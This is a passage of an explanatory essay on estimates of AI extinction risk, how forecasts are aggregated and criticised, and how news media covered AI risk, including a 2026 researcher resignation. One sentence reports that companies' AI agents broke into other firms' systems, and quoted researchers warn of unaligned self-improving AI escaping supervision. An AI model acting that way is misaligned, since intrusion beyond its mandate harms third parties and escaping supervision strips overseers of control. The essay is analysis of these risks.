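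Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts (only five people). This is a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates. Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community who often talk to one another.

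Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

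Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual accuracy did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-term risk. The experts' accuracy about how fast AI improves therefore doesn't show that they are also right about extinction.

The errors about progress suggest that the superforecasters' figure is too low by their own reasoning. After the tournament, superforecasters who answered a further questionnaire gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, compared with 0.225% without that assumption. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question left out the words "caused by AI", so part of the increase could come from other threats. Faster progress should therefore have raised both groups' estimates since 2022, but left them far apart.

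### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports in its first results that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median therefore doesn't show how far apart the experts are or how unsure each of them is.

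Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answers depended on how quickly AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

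| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are probably the most useful recent figures, because readers can combine them with their own view of AI progress. For someone who thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely and ignores everything in between, the risk by 2100 is about 6%. The figures are not extinction probabilities, and they don't show that experts have become more worried. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same death toll by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, but they were different people.

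The panel has its own problems with wording. An online critic objects in *A major flaw* that an earlier question made respondents choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress, without a "none of these" option. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute also had to revise its description of some early results after criticism.

### Five answers and three averages

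Even if everyone answers the same question, the headline figure depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is about 23%.

A less familiar method uses odds. If *p* is a probability, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. Multiplying the five odds gives about 0.0000012, and the fifth root of that is 0.065. Converting back,

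0.065 / (1 + 0.065) = 6.1%

This is the geometric mean of odds. The table shows how each result changes when one expert adopts a more extreme view.

| Method | Original answers | 90% becomes 99% | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 23.2% | 25.0% | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, but the geometric mean of odds can fall a lot. If one expert answers 0%, the geometric mean gives 0% whatever the others believe, so the difference between LeCun's "0%" and "below 1%" would matter a great deal.

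The right choice depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five has the correct model and we have no idea which, our probability should be the mean of their estimates. If all five are making noisy guesses from similar evidence, a method less sensitive to one high answer makes more sense.

Bates's argument in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* rests on this choice. The essay estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6%, and Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In an online discussion of the essay, Bates conceded that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

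That argument is strong when the uncertainty is one person's own. If you think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, your overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. That is the figure to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Journalists have the same choice of figures when they report real surveys. A journalist using Grace and colleagues' data could truthfully write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that the average estimate is 16%, or that about half of those who answered the question on loss of control gave at least 10%. Readers will probably find the first statement much less alarming than the last.

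### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should ignore all these figures. They recognise three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, known as a reference class. An astronomer can combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with a physical model to estimate how often large ones occur. Or a forecaster with a good record can ask us to trust their judgement.

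Narayanan and Kapoor say none of the three methods works for AI extinction. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor guides to whether people will lose control of superintelligence, and no theory lets us calculate the risk as physics does for asteroids. That leaves judgement, and the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament seem to them like ordinary speculation. In September 2026 the newsletter Big Technology called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and said that adding a percentage makes guesses look like mathematics. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, thinks some predictions rest on so many untestable assumptions that the discussion resembles one about faith, according to the Romanian outlet Mediafax, citing Nature.

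Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks from a forecaster's track record. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

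This is too strong as a general claim, because testing people on rare events alone could show whether they exaggerate small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability was one in 10,000. Probably none of them would happen, and if 1% were correct, the chance of that would be only about 5%. But there aren't 300 independent events that resemble an AI takeover, so the conclusion still holds for this question.

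They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people tend to enter AI research believing that AI will change the world, and because a high P(doom) can signal commitment in the safety community. Their argument from the logarithmic scoring rule is less convincing. The rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. The mean may well be higher than the middle of the range, but it is the person's actual probability, not an exaggeration.

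The most damaging objection is probably that the estimates depend on how the question is worded. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events as examples. Most of them evidently had no number in mind before they read the question. Wording may have less effect on researchers who have thought about the subject and on forecasters more used to small probabilities, but nobody seems to know how much less.

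Wording can't explain all the differences between the estimates, since the superforecasters and the experts in the tournament answered the same questions. The objections are a strong reason not to treat 3% and 5% as different findings, but they do much less to undermine the observation that many people who know AI well do not regard the danger as negligible. That observation has held up in several surveys with different wordings and respondents.

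### The number nobody states

Refusing to give a probability doesn't keep it out of the decision. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, and would pay up to $100 trillion to avoid the catastrophe. The measure is worth its cost if

*p* × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which holds whenever *p* is above 0.1%. A government that accepts the other figures and still declines to spend is acting as though *p* were below 0.1%, even if every official insists that the risk can't be quantified. Once someone writes the number down, other people can dispute it. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, defends forecasting on similar grounds in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Published estimates may be wrong, but they let people explain where and why they differ.

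The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify any particular estimate. The government might also have declined because it doubted that the measure would work, so we can infer a probability from its choice only if everything else is fixed. The reply also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint. They accept that one can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to a state limiting people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to the people affected.

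One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers makes the good point that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that.

P(doom) estimates can be ambiguous about whether they already account for people's efforts to prevent disaster. The chance that an asteroid wipes us out, for example, is tiny partly because people would try to deflect it, so the low risk is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, some LEAP forecasters gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before 10% of the world's population died. Their forecasts are therefore not a reason to reject such laws. Policymakers need estimates of the risk both with and without a measure, but the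 surveys rarely collect both.

### Expected value and tiny probabilities

People usually weigh a risk by multiplying its probability by what is at stake. With 8.2 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to about 31 million expected deaths and the experts' 3% to about 246 million. The estimates differ eightfold, but either would justify a large effort if people had good ways to reduce the risk. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned this way. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats.

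The method becomes unreliable when the stakes include everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, cutting its probability by one in a billion counts as saving 10 million lives, more than almost any other project could save. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. The results are also unstable, because someone else can propose a one-in-a-billion chance that slowing AI would delay a discovery humanity needs to survive, and the calculation then favours the opposite policy just as strongly.

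This is a good reason not to act on probabilities invented to fill a gap in an argument, but it doesn't apply to a risk of 1%. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that, and doing so isn't a Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications, even without counting future generations. They object to the 1% figure because it has no sound basis.

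Another common answer is precaution, which means acting against a grave threat before the evidence is conclusive. It justifies taking the danger seriously without an agreed probability. But strict measures can also do serious harm, for example by delaying medical treatments or leaving the most powerful systems to the least careful developers. Someone still has to compare these harms with the danger from AI, and a general rule to be careful doesn't provide a way to do that.

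### Choosing without an agreed probability

Economists and policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when decision-makers can't agree on the probabilities or on a model for estimating them. One approach is to start with the decision and work backwards. A researcher writing in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends working out how high or low P(doom) would have to be to change the decision.

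As a made-up example, suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Light measures, such as audits and incident reporting, cost 1 unit and remove 20% of the risk. A halt to development costs 30 units and removes 80%. The table gives the cost of each policy plus the expected loss that remains.

| Policy | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Light measures | 1.8 | 41 | 161 |
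| Halt | 30.2 | 40 | 70 |

Doing nothing is best if the risk is below 0.5%, light measures are best from there to about 4.8%, and a halt is best above that. The choice depends only on which range the risk falls in, but the published medians fall in all three. Doing nothing is best at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and light measures are best at the tournament experts' 3%. A halt is narrowly best at the 5% from Grace and colleagues' survey, although that figure also covers disempowerment and has no time limit.

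Another approach needs no probability estimate. It compares each policy with the best one available at every level of risk, then chooses the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest. Light measures do badly if the risk is 20%, when they are 91 units worse than a halt. A halt does worst if the risk is 0.1%, when it is about 29 units worse than doing nothing, so the halt is chosen. If a halt cost 100 units instead of 30, light measures would be chosen. The choice now depends on the cost of stopping AI development instead of the probability of doom. That cost is also hard to estimate, but economists have some relevant experience.

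Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". In the example, light measures would meet that standard if they also prevented at least one unit of ordinary harm, which seems realistic. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Most of them expect the cause to be cyberattacks or faults in critical infrastructure. Audits, better computer security and systems that people can shut down without chaos would be worth having against those dangers alone. Stronger defences against pandemics would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

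But the reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also noted that policies should help if the risk is high, too. If the true risk were 20%, the light measures in the example would only reduce it to 16%. Governments that adopt only what everyone can accept are counting on the risk not being that high. They could depend less on that by preparing stricter measures now and deciding in advance what evidence would bring them into force. They may need such plans fairly soon, since the median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

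## What news coverage of AI risk says and leaves out

Few people read forecasting surveys. Most learn about their estimates from journalists, who choose what to mention, whom to quote and what to put in the headline. Those choices can mislead readers even if every sentence in the story is true. Communication researchers use the term "framing" for the way a news story's selection and emphasis suggest what a subject is about and how to judge it.

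Critics of AI coverage object when reporters rely on sources with something to sell, prefer bad news to good, or present the subject as a fight between two camps. They also object when reporters write about "AI risks" without saying which risks they mean, or describe a catastrophe without the assumptions it depends on. Researchers can measure some of these habits by content analysis, which means sorting many articles by fixed rules and counting the results.

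*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined AI coverage in three leading American newspapers. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage on 18 popular free news sites before and after ChatGPT's launch. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the AI harms reported by news outlets in 27 countries. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared the lessons in articles about AI from four regions.

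| Study | Articles about AI | Period | Who or what sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three graduate students |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 | June 2022 to May 2023 | Language software, plus two people for a sample |
| Allaham and colleagues | 42,853 | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 1,060 human labels |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 | January 2022 to September 2024 | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash |

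All four studies cover only English-language news from October 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how the press covered the hacking incidents of 2026 or the warnings that followed. Piper and Pearman expect the tone of each region's press to change slowly, which seems plausible, but reporters' topics can change within a week.

### How often extinction comes up

Allaham and colleagues found that only a small share of news articles about harm from AI mentioned existential risk, which suggests that the press has not been preoccupied with extinction. They had GPT-4o list the negative effects in each article and assign each effect to a category. Of the 16,312 articles with at least one negative effect, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Of the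 six categories they report, only environmental risks were rarer than existential ones, at 1.86%.

The 7.24% amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the media focused more on harm that was already happening than on public figures' warnings of superintelligence. For the period up to October 2024, this is good evidence against the complaint that extinction dominated the news.

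The exact figure is less reliable. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human labels, and errors matter more in a small category. If it wrongly marked 1% of the other articles as existential, that would account for about 150 of the 1,180. Some relevant stories also fall under other categories. Advice on building biological weapons counts as "content safety", for example, although such misuse is one of the main ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The researchers could not collect most paywalled articles, so their sample underrepresents subscription newspapers.

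Counting articles also gives a long front-page story the same weight as a passing mention, and nobody knows what the right percentage would be. If 7% of coverage were about extinction, every one of those stories could still exaggerate the risk.

Coverage varied somewhat with outlets' political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. The figure was 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, though the sample contained few of their articles. The outlets rated as least biased reported less on almost every kind of risk.

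### Who gets quoted

People have long complained that technology reporters repeat what companies tell them. A 2018 report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism was titled *An industry-led debate*, and critics have blamed business influence for coverage that plays down AI's risks. Vicsek and colleagues found a pattern that fits this complaint when they recorded whether the people quoted in an article had a stake in the AI product it discussed. They counted university researchers who had helped to develop the product as having a stake.

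| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but the choice of sources may not have caused all of them. A reporter covering the launch of a useful product will talk to its makers, and the story might have been favourable whoever the reporter called. Journalists also don't always accept what their sources tell them. Of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still emphasised costs, compared with 7% of those in the Wall Street Journal.

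Overall the three newspapers were fairly restrained. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Grand promises were rare, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, except in articles that criticised them as hype, and only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The articles date from the year before ChatGPT's release, when newspapers had much less reason to discuss the subject.

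Relying on a few sources can also narrow the range of expert opinion readers see, making their impression of what experts think depend heavily on who those sources are. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research showing that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in 30 years of American and British coverage. They also found that articles published after ChatGPT's launch quoted people more often and mentioned more executives and political leaders.

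By 2026 the complaint that reporters repeat industry claims also applied to warnings, because some of the most frightening claims now came from inside the companies. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argued that it "seems reckless" to dismiss the insiders, since they see models that the public doesn't. That access is a good reason to listen to them about what existing models have done, but a weaker reason to accept their forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet. Reporters who defer to insiders can end up repeating their warnings as uncritically as they once repeated the industry's promises.

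### Bad news as a habit

Negative stories about AI may reflect a judgement about AI, or just the way a country's journalists write about everything. Piper and Pearman tried to separate the two. They used language models to summarise each article's lesson in one sentence, choose keywords that summed it up, and classify its overall tone. Articles from North America stood out for keywords such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed". Those from China, India and the Middle East more often stressed progress and cooperation.

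Cautionary lessons were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from the other regions. When Piper and Pearman compared articles of the same tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. About two-thirds of the difference was therefore associated with the generally darker tone of North American news.

Holding tone constant may remove too much, because it also removes some real concern about AI. An article about AI-assisted fraud, for example, is negative because of what it reports. A more convincing comparison uses 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. North American coverage of AI was more negative than coverage elsewhere, but 33.1% of the region's articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of its articles that were not mainly about AI.

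More positive coverage elsewhere isn't necessarily more accurate. China's press, for example, is under state control and has its own reasons to celebrate technology. The study doesn't show whether extinction gets too much attention, because it counts stories about bias, regulation and responsibility as "caution" too. It mainly shows that readers can learn little about AI in particular from a grim tone in an American newspaper.

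### Warnings with and without a subject

The launch of ChatGPT changed both the amount of news coverage of AI and the way journalists wrote about it. In Ryazanov and colleagues' sample, the number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month. The share of articles that used language related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and descriptions of someone giving a warning became about three times as common relative to other content. Part of this increase reflects events, since the period includes the open letter of March 2023, which gave reporters more warnings to report.

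A news story about a warning can easily mislead readers without stating anything false. "Researcher warns that AI could end humanity" is true if the researcher said so, whether or not the warning has any merit. A careful reporter would also ask what the researcher expects to happen and why.

Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 sentences that used danger-related language, half from before the launch and half from after. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

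| Share of the sentences | First reader, before → after | Second reader, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of danger | 35% → 64% | 31% → 67.5% |
| The danger is very broad or unspecified | 13% → 28% | 16% → 30.5% |
| The danger is more specific | 22% → 36% | 15% → 37% |

Mentions of vague threats roughly doubled, and Ryazanov and colleagues describe a growing "unspecified worry". But mentions of specific dangers such as fraud, cheating in exams and harm to mental health also grew. Among the sentences that presented AI as a danger, one reader found that the vague share rose from 37% to 44%, while the other found that it fell from 52% to 45%. The press clearly warned more after ChatGPT, but the two readers disagree on whether its typical warning became less specific.

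Vagueness still matters for existential risk, because "the risks of AI" can mean anything from a biased hiring program to human extinction. However, the study examined only single sentences that mention AI, so it may have counted a danger as unspecified even when the next sentence explained it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The September 2026 episode shows how a warning changes when it is reported in headlines. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

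Several people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

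By the next evening the story led the PBS News Hour, which reported that concerns about AI had "erupted across the tech world". Coxon appeared on CNN and spoke to the Wall Street Journal and WIRED. The Associated Press wrote that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Others reported 100 million *views*, which can include several by the same person.

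Axios opened its report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade". Coxon had given that date, but Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but Axios's sentence gave readers no reason to suspect that the two researchers had given different dates.

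The headlines also left out some important conditions. Hubinger had said that current models are not an extinction threat. The International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN "right now there's no risk of extinction", because today's models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He feared an intelligence explosion that people could not supervise. His forecast therefore depends on AI improving itself very quickly, on alignment failing, and on the resulting system being able to kill everyone. A reader who doubts any of these steps has a reason to doubt the forecast, but the headlines don't mention them.

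Coxon also qualified his accusation against Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried that pressure to win would make companies cut corners later, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This is a much weaker claim than the one many people had first read in his post, that "neither company is acting responsibly".

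Journalists are only partly to blame for this. Coxon and Hubinger wrote the blunt sentences themselves, and some of Coxon's interviews were more alarming than his post. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Reporters also published the qualifications. Further down its story, Axios called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", and explained that nobody was describing an imminent threat. Huamani's report for the Associated Press was restrained throughout, attributing the fear to "some" people working on AI and giving no probability. The distortion was mostly in headlines and opening sentences, which are what most people see when others share a story.

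Criticism came quickly. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, objected that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what to do. This is partly unfair, because he had suggested coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. But those suggestions were for laboratories and governments, and an ordinary reader could reasonably wonder what use the warning was. Others suspected a marketing stunt. That seems unlikely in Coxon's case, because he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), though his departure doesn't show what the companies' motives were.

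### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Researchers had already made most of Coxon's points. Lichtenberg compares his post with those of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, got 6.1 million views. Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, more than sixteen times Leike's total, and the quality of the argument can't explain a difference that large.

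Lichtenberg's explanation is partly political. By September most Americans had turned against the rapid construction of data centres, so a warning about AI companies found a receptive audience. Politicians from both parties then took it up. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. This can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence for or against Coxon's forecast.

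Lichtenberg gives too little weight to the events of the summer. In the two months before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. No company had reported this when Leike resigned. Some of the people who ignored Leike and listened to Coxon may have been responding to this new evidence, which is a sensible reason to pay more attention.

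The episode also shows a limit of content analysis. Much of the audience saw the warning on X before any journalist had written about it, so even an up-to-date study of news articles would miss the text that most of those people read. Such a study would also distinguish views from worry, whereas the Tom's Guide article *How AI 'Could kill us all'* conflated them when it reported that the week had left "millions of people worried". View counts show that a post appeared on many screens, but finding out how many people it worried would require a survey.

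### Two camps and the people between them

Conflict makes a complicated subject easier to follow, and there is plenty of conflict over AI. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes a "widening battle" in which OpenAI and the Trump administration champion the "accelerationists", who want fast development, while effective altruists and others want guardrails. There was a real political fight like this in 2025. But nine months after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive publicly agreed with the head of Anthropic that development should slow down. Anyone who had learned the subject as a fight between two sides would find that hard to understand.

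Presenting two opposing camps is an even worse guide to expert opinion. A television debate between Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of catastrophe, and LeCun, who puts the chance near zero, could easily lead viewers to conclude that experts are divided between these positions. But the median researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance at 5%. Neither guest would represent someone with that view, who thinks that humanity will very probably survive but that the danger is still far too great to ignore.

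Field's smaller survey supports the same point. Some respondents wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, and some thought people generally overstate such risks. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents held both views and don't fit on either side of a debate that treats "worried" and "sceptical" as opposites.

It is unclear how often news stories present such debates. Vicsek and colleagues recorded the employers and interests of the people quoted but not their opinions on extinction, and the other three content analyses did not count pairs of opposing experts. The complaint about false balance is plausible, but these data neither support nor refute it.

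The Axios report on Coxon relied on three worried researchers from one company and gave one sentence to critics, who accused the companies of hype. It omitted a more interesting group, the experts who accept that the companies are sincere but still think the estimates are too high. A sentence on how a large group of researchers had answered the same question would have helped readers more than another quotation from either side. That sentence would need to state the exact outcome and period the question covered, because the answers change so much with the wording.

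### Who pays for the reporting

Critics of the AI safety movement argue instead that donors are buying gloomy coverage. Their main example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022. The center says its fellowship gives early-career journalists training, a stipend of up to $70,000 and nine months in a major newsroom. Fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times.

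Some of the money comes from organisations that campaign or make grants on AI risk, including the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. The largest donor is the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

The dispute became public in late 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. OpenAI complained to NBC that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and NBC added a note about the connection. Tani reports that the company objected to the story's funder, not its reporting.

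Cillian Crosson, who runs the Tarbell Center, replied that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from what fellows write and that the center never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company also said that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, including stories that were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, but suggests that editors think carefully before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, Tani's employer, had briefly taken on a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

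The Washington Examiner concedes that some fellows' headlines are positive. It argues that negative headlines attract more readers and often suit effective altruists. Both claims may be true, but a preference for bad news isn't evidence of donor influence. Editors want readers whoever pays the reporter, and Piper and Pearman found even more negativity in North American stories unrelated to Tarbell's subject.

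A better argument is that funding can change coverage without anyone interfering with a story. A foundation that thinks AI is dangerous can pay for more reporters to cover AI, and some of them will write about danger because that is what they find. Every article might be accurate and independent, and the public would still read more about AI's dangers than it otherwise would. A firewall can't prevent this, because it protects the content of stories but doesn't limit how many people work on a subject. Tarbell could fairly answer that AI companies employ large communications departments to influence the same coverage, and that someone has to pay for journalism that examines those companies.

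Tarbell's funding for journalism is growing. It planned to give out $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, on top of its fellowships. In October 2026 it promised at least $10 million by the end of 2027 for newsrooms and independent projects (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The money can pay for entire new reporting teams (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

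None of the content analyses recorded who paid the reporters, so they can't show whether such grants bias coverage. The low share of stories about extinction up to October 2024 suggests that any effect on that subject was small at the time, but the new programme is much larger. A fair test would compare the subjects and tone of fellows' articles with those of articles that other reporters wrote for the same newsroom in the same months. Until then, newsrooms could at least name the donor in stories that concern it, which NBC did only after OpenAI complained.

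## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms or serve the companies?

Even accurate stories about extinction could do damage if they drew attention and resources away from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, fraud and lost work. Critics who make this argument often add that AI companies warn of extinction because the warnings are good for business. The two complaints need separate treatment, because a company's motives for giving a warning don't determine whether it is true or whether it distracts people.

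### The case that it distracts

AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints the core of an editorial that the journal Nature published in June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Nature's editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. According to Marginal Revolution's blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), they wanted governments to consult researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. The post criticises the editors for dismissing the danger of extinction without engaging with it.

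Gebru had already objected to the open letter of March 2023. In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (DAIR, 2023), published by the research institute she founded, she and her co-authors complained that the letter steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored actual harm. They blamed that harm on the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Thorstad similarly argued in a 2024 blog post, summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, that politicians can talk about future catastrophes to divert attention from their failure to deal with present problems.

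Talk of extinction can distract from present harms even if nobody acts in bad faith. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight, and give too little to present harms and to other threats to humanity, such as drug-resistant microbes.

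Two articles from 2026 put the argument more bluntly. Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making. He points out that official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) finds the timing of that September's warnings suspicious because they came just as people across the political spectrum were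 turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

These sequences of events fit the distraction argument but don't prove it. Von der Leyen may have wanted lighter rules for economic reasons, and the EU still adopted the Act in 2024, with rules for AI in hiring and credit decisions. AlgorithmWatch's official position is also milder than Kayser-Bril's article, as the organization takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the only focus.

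### The premises and the replies

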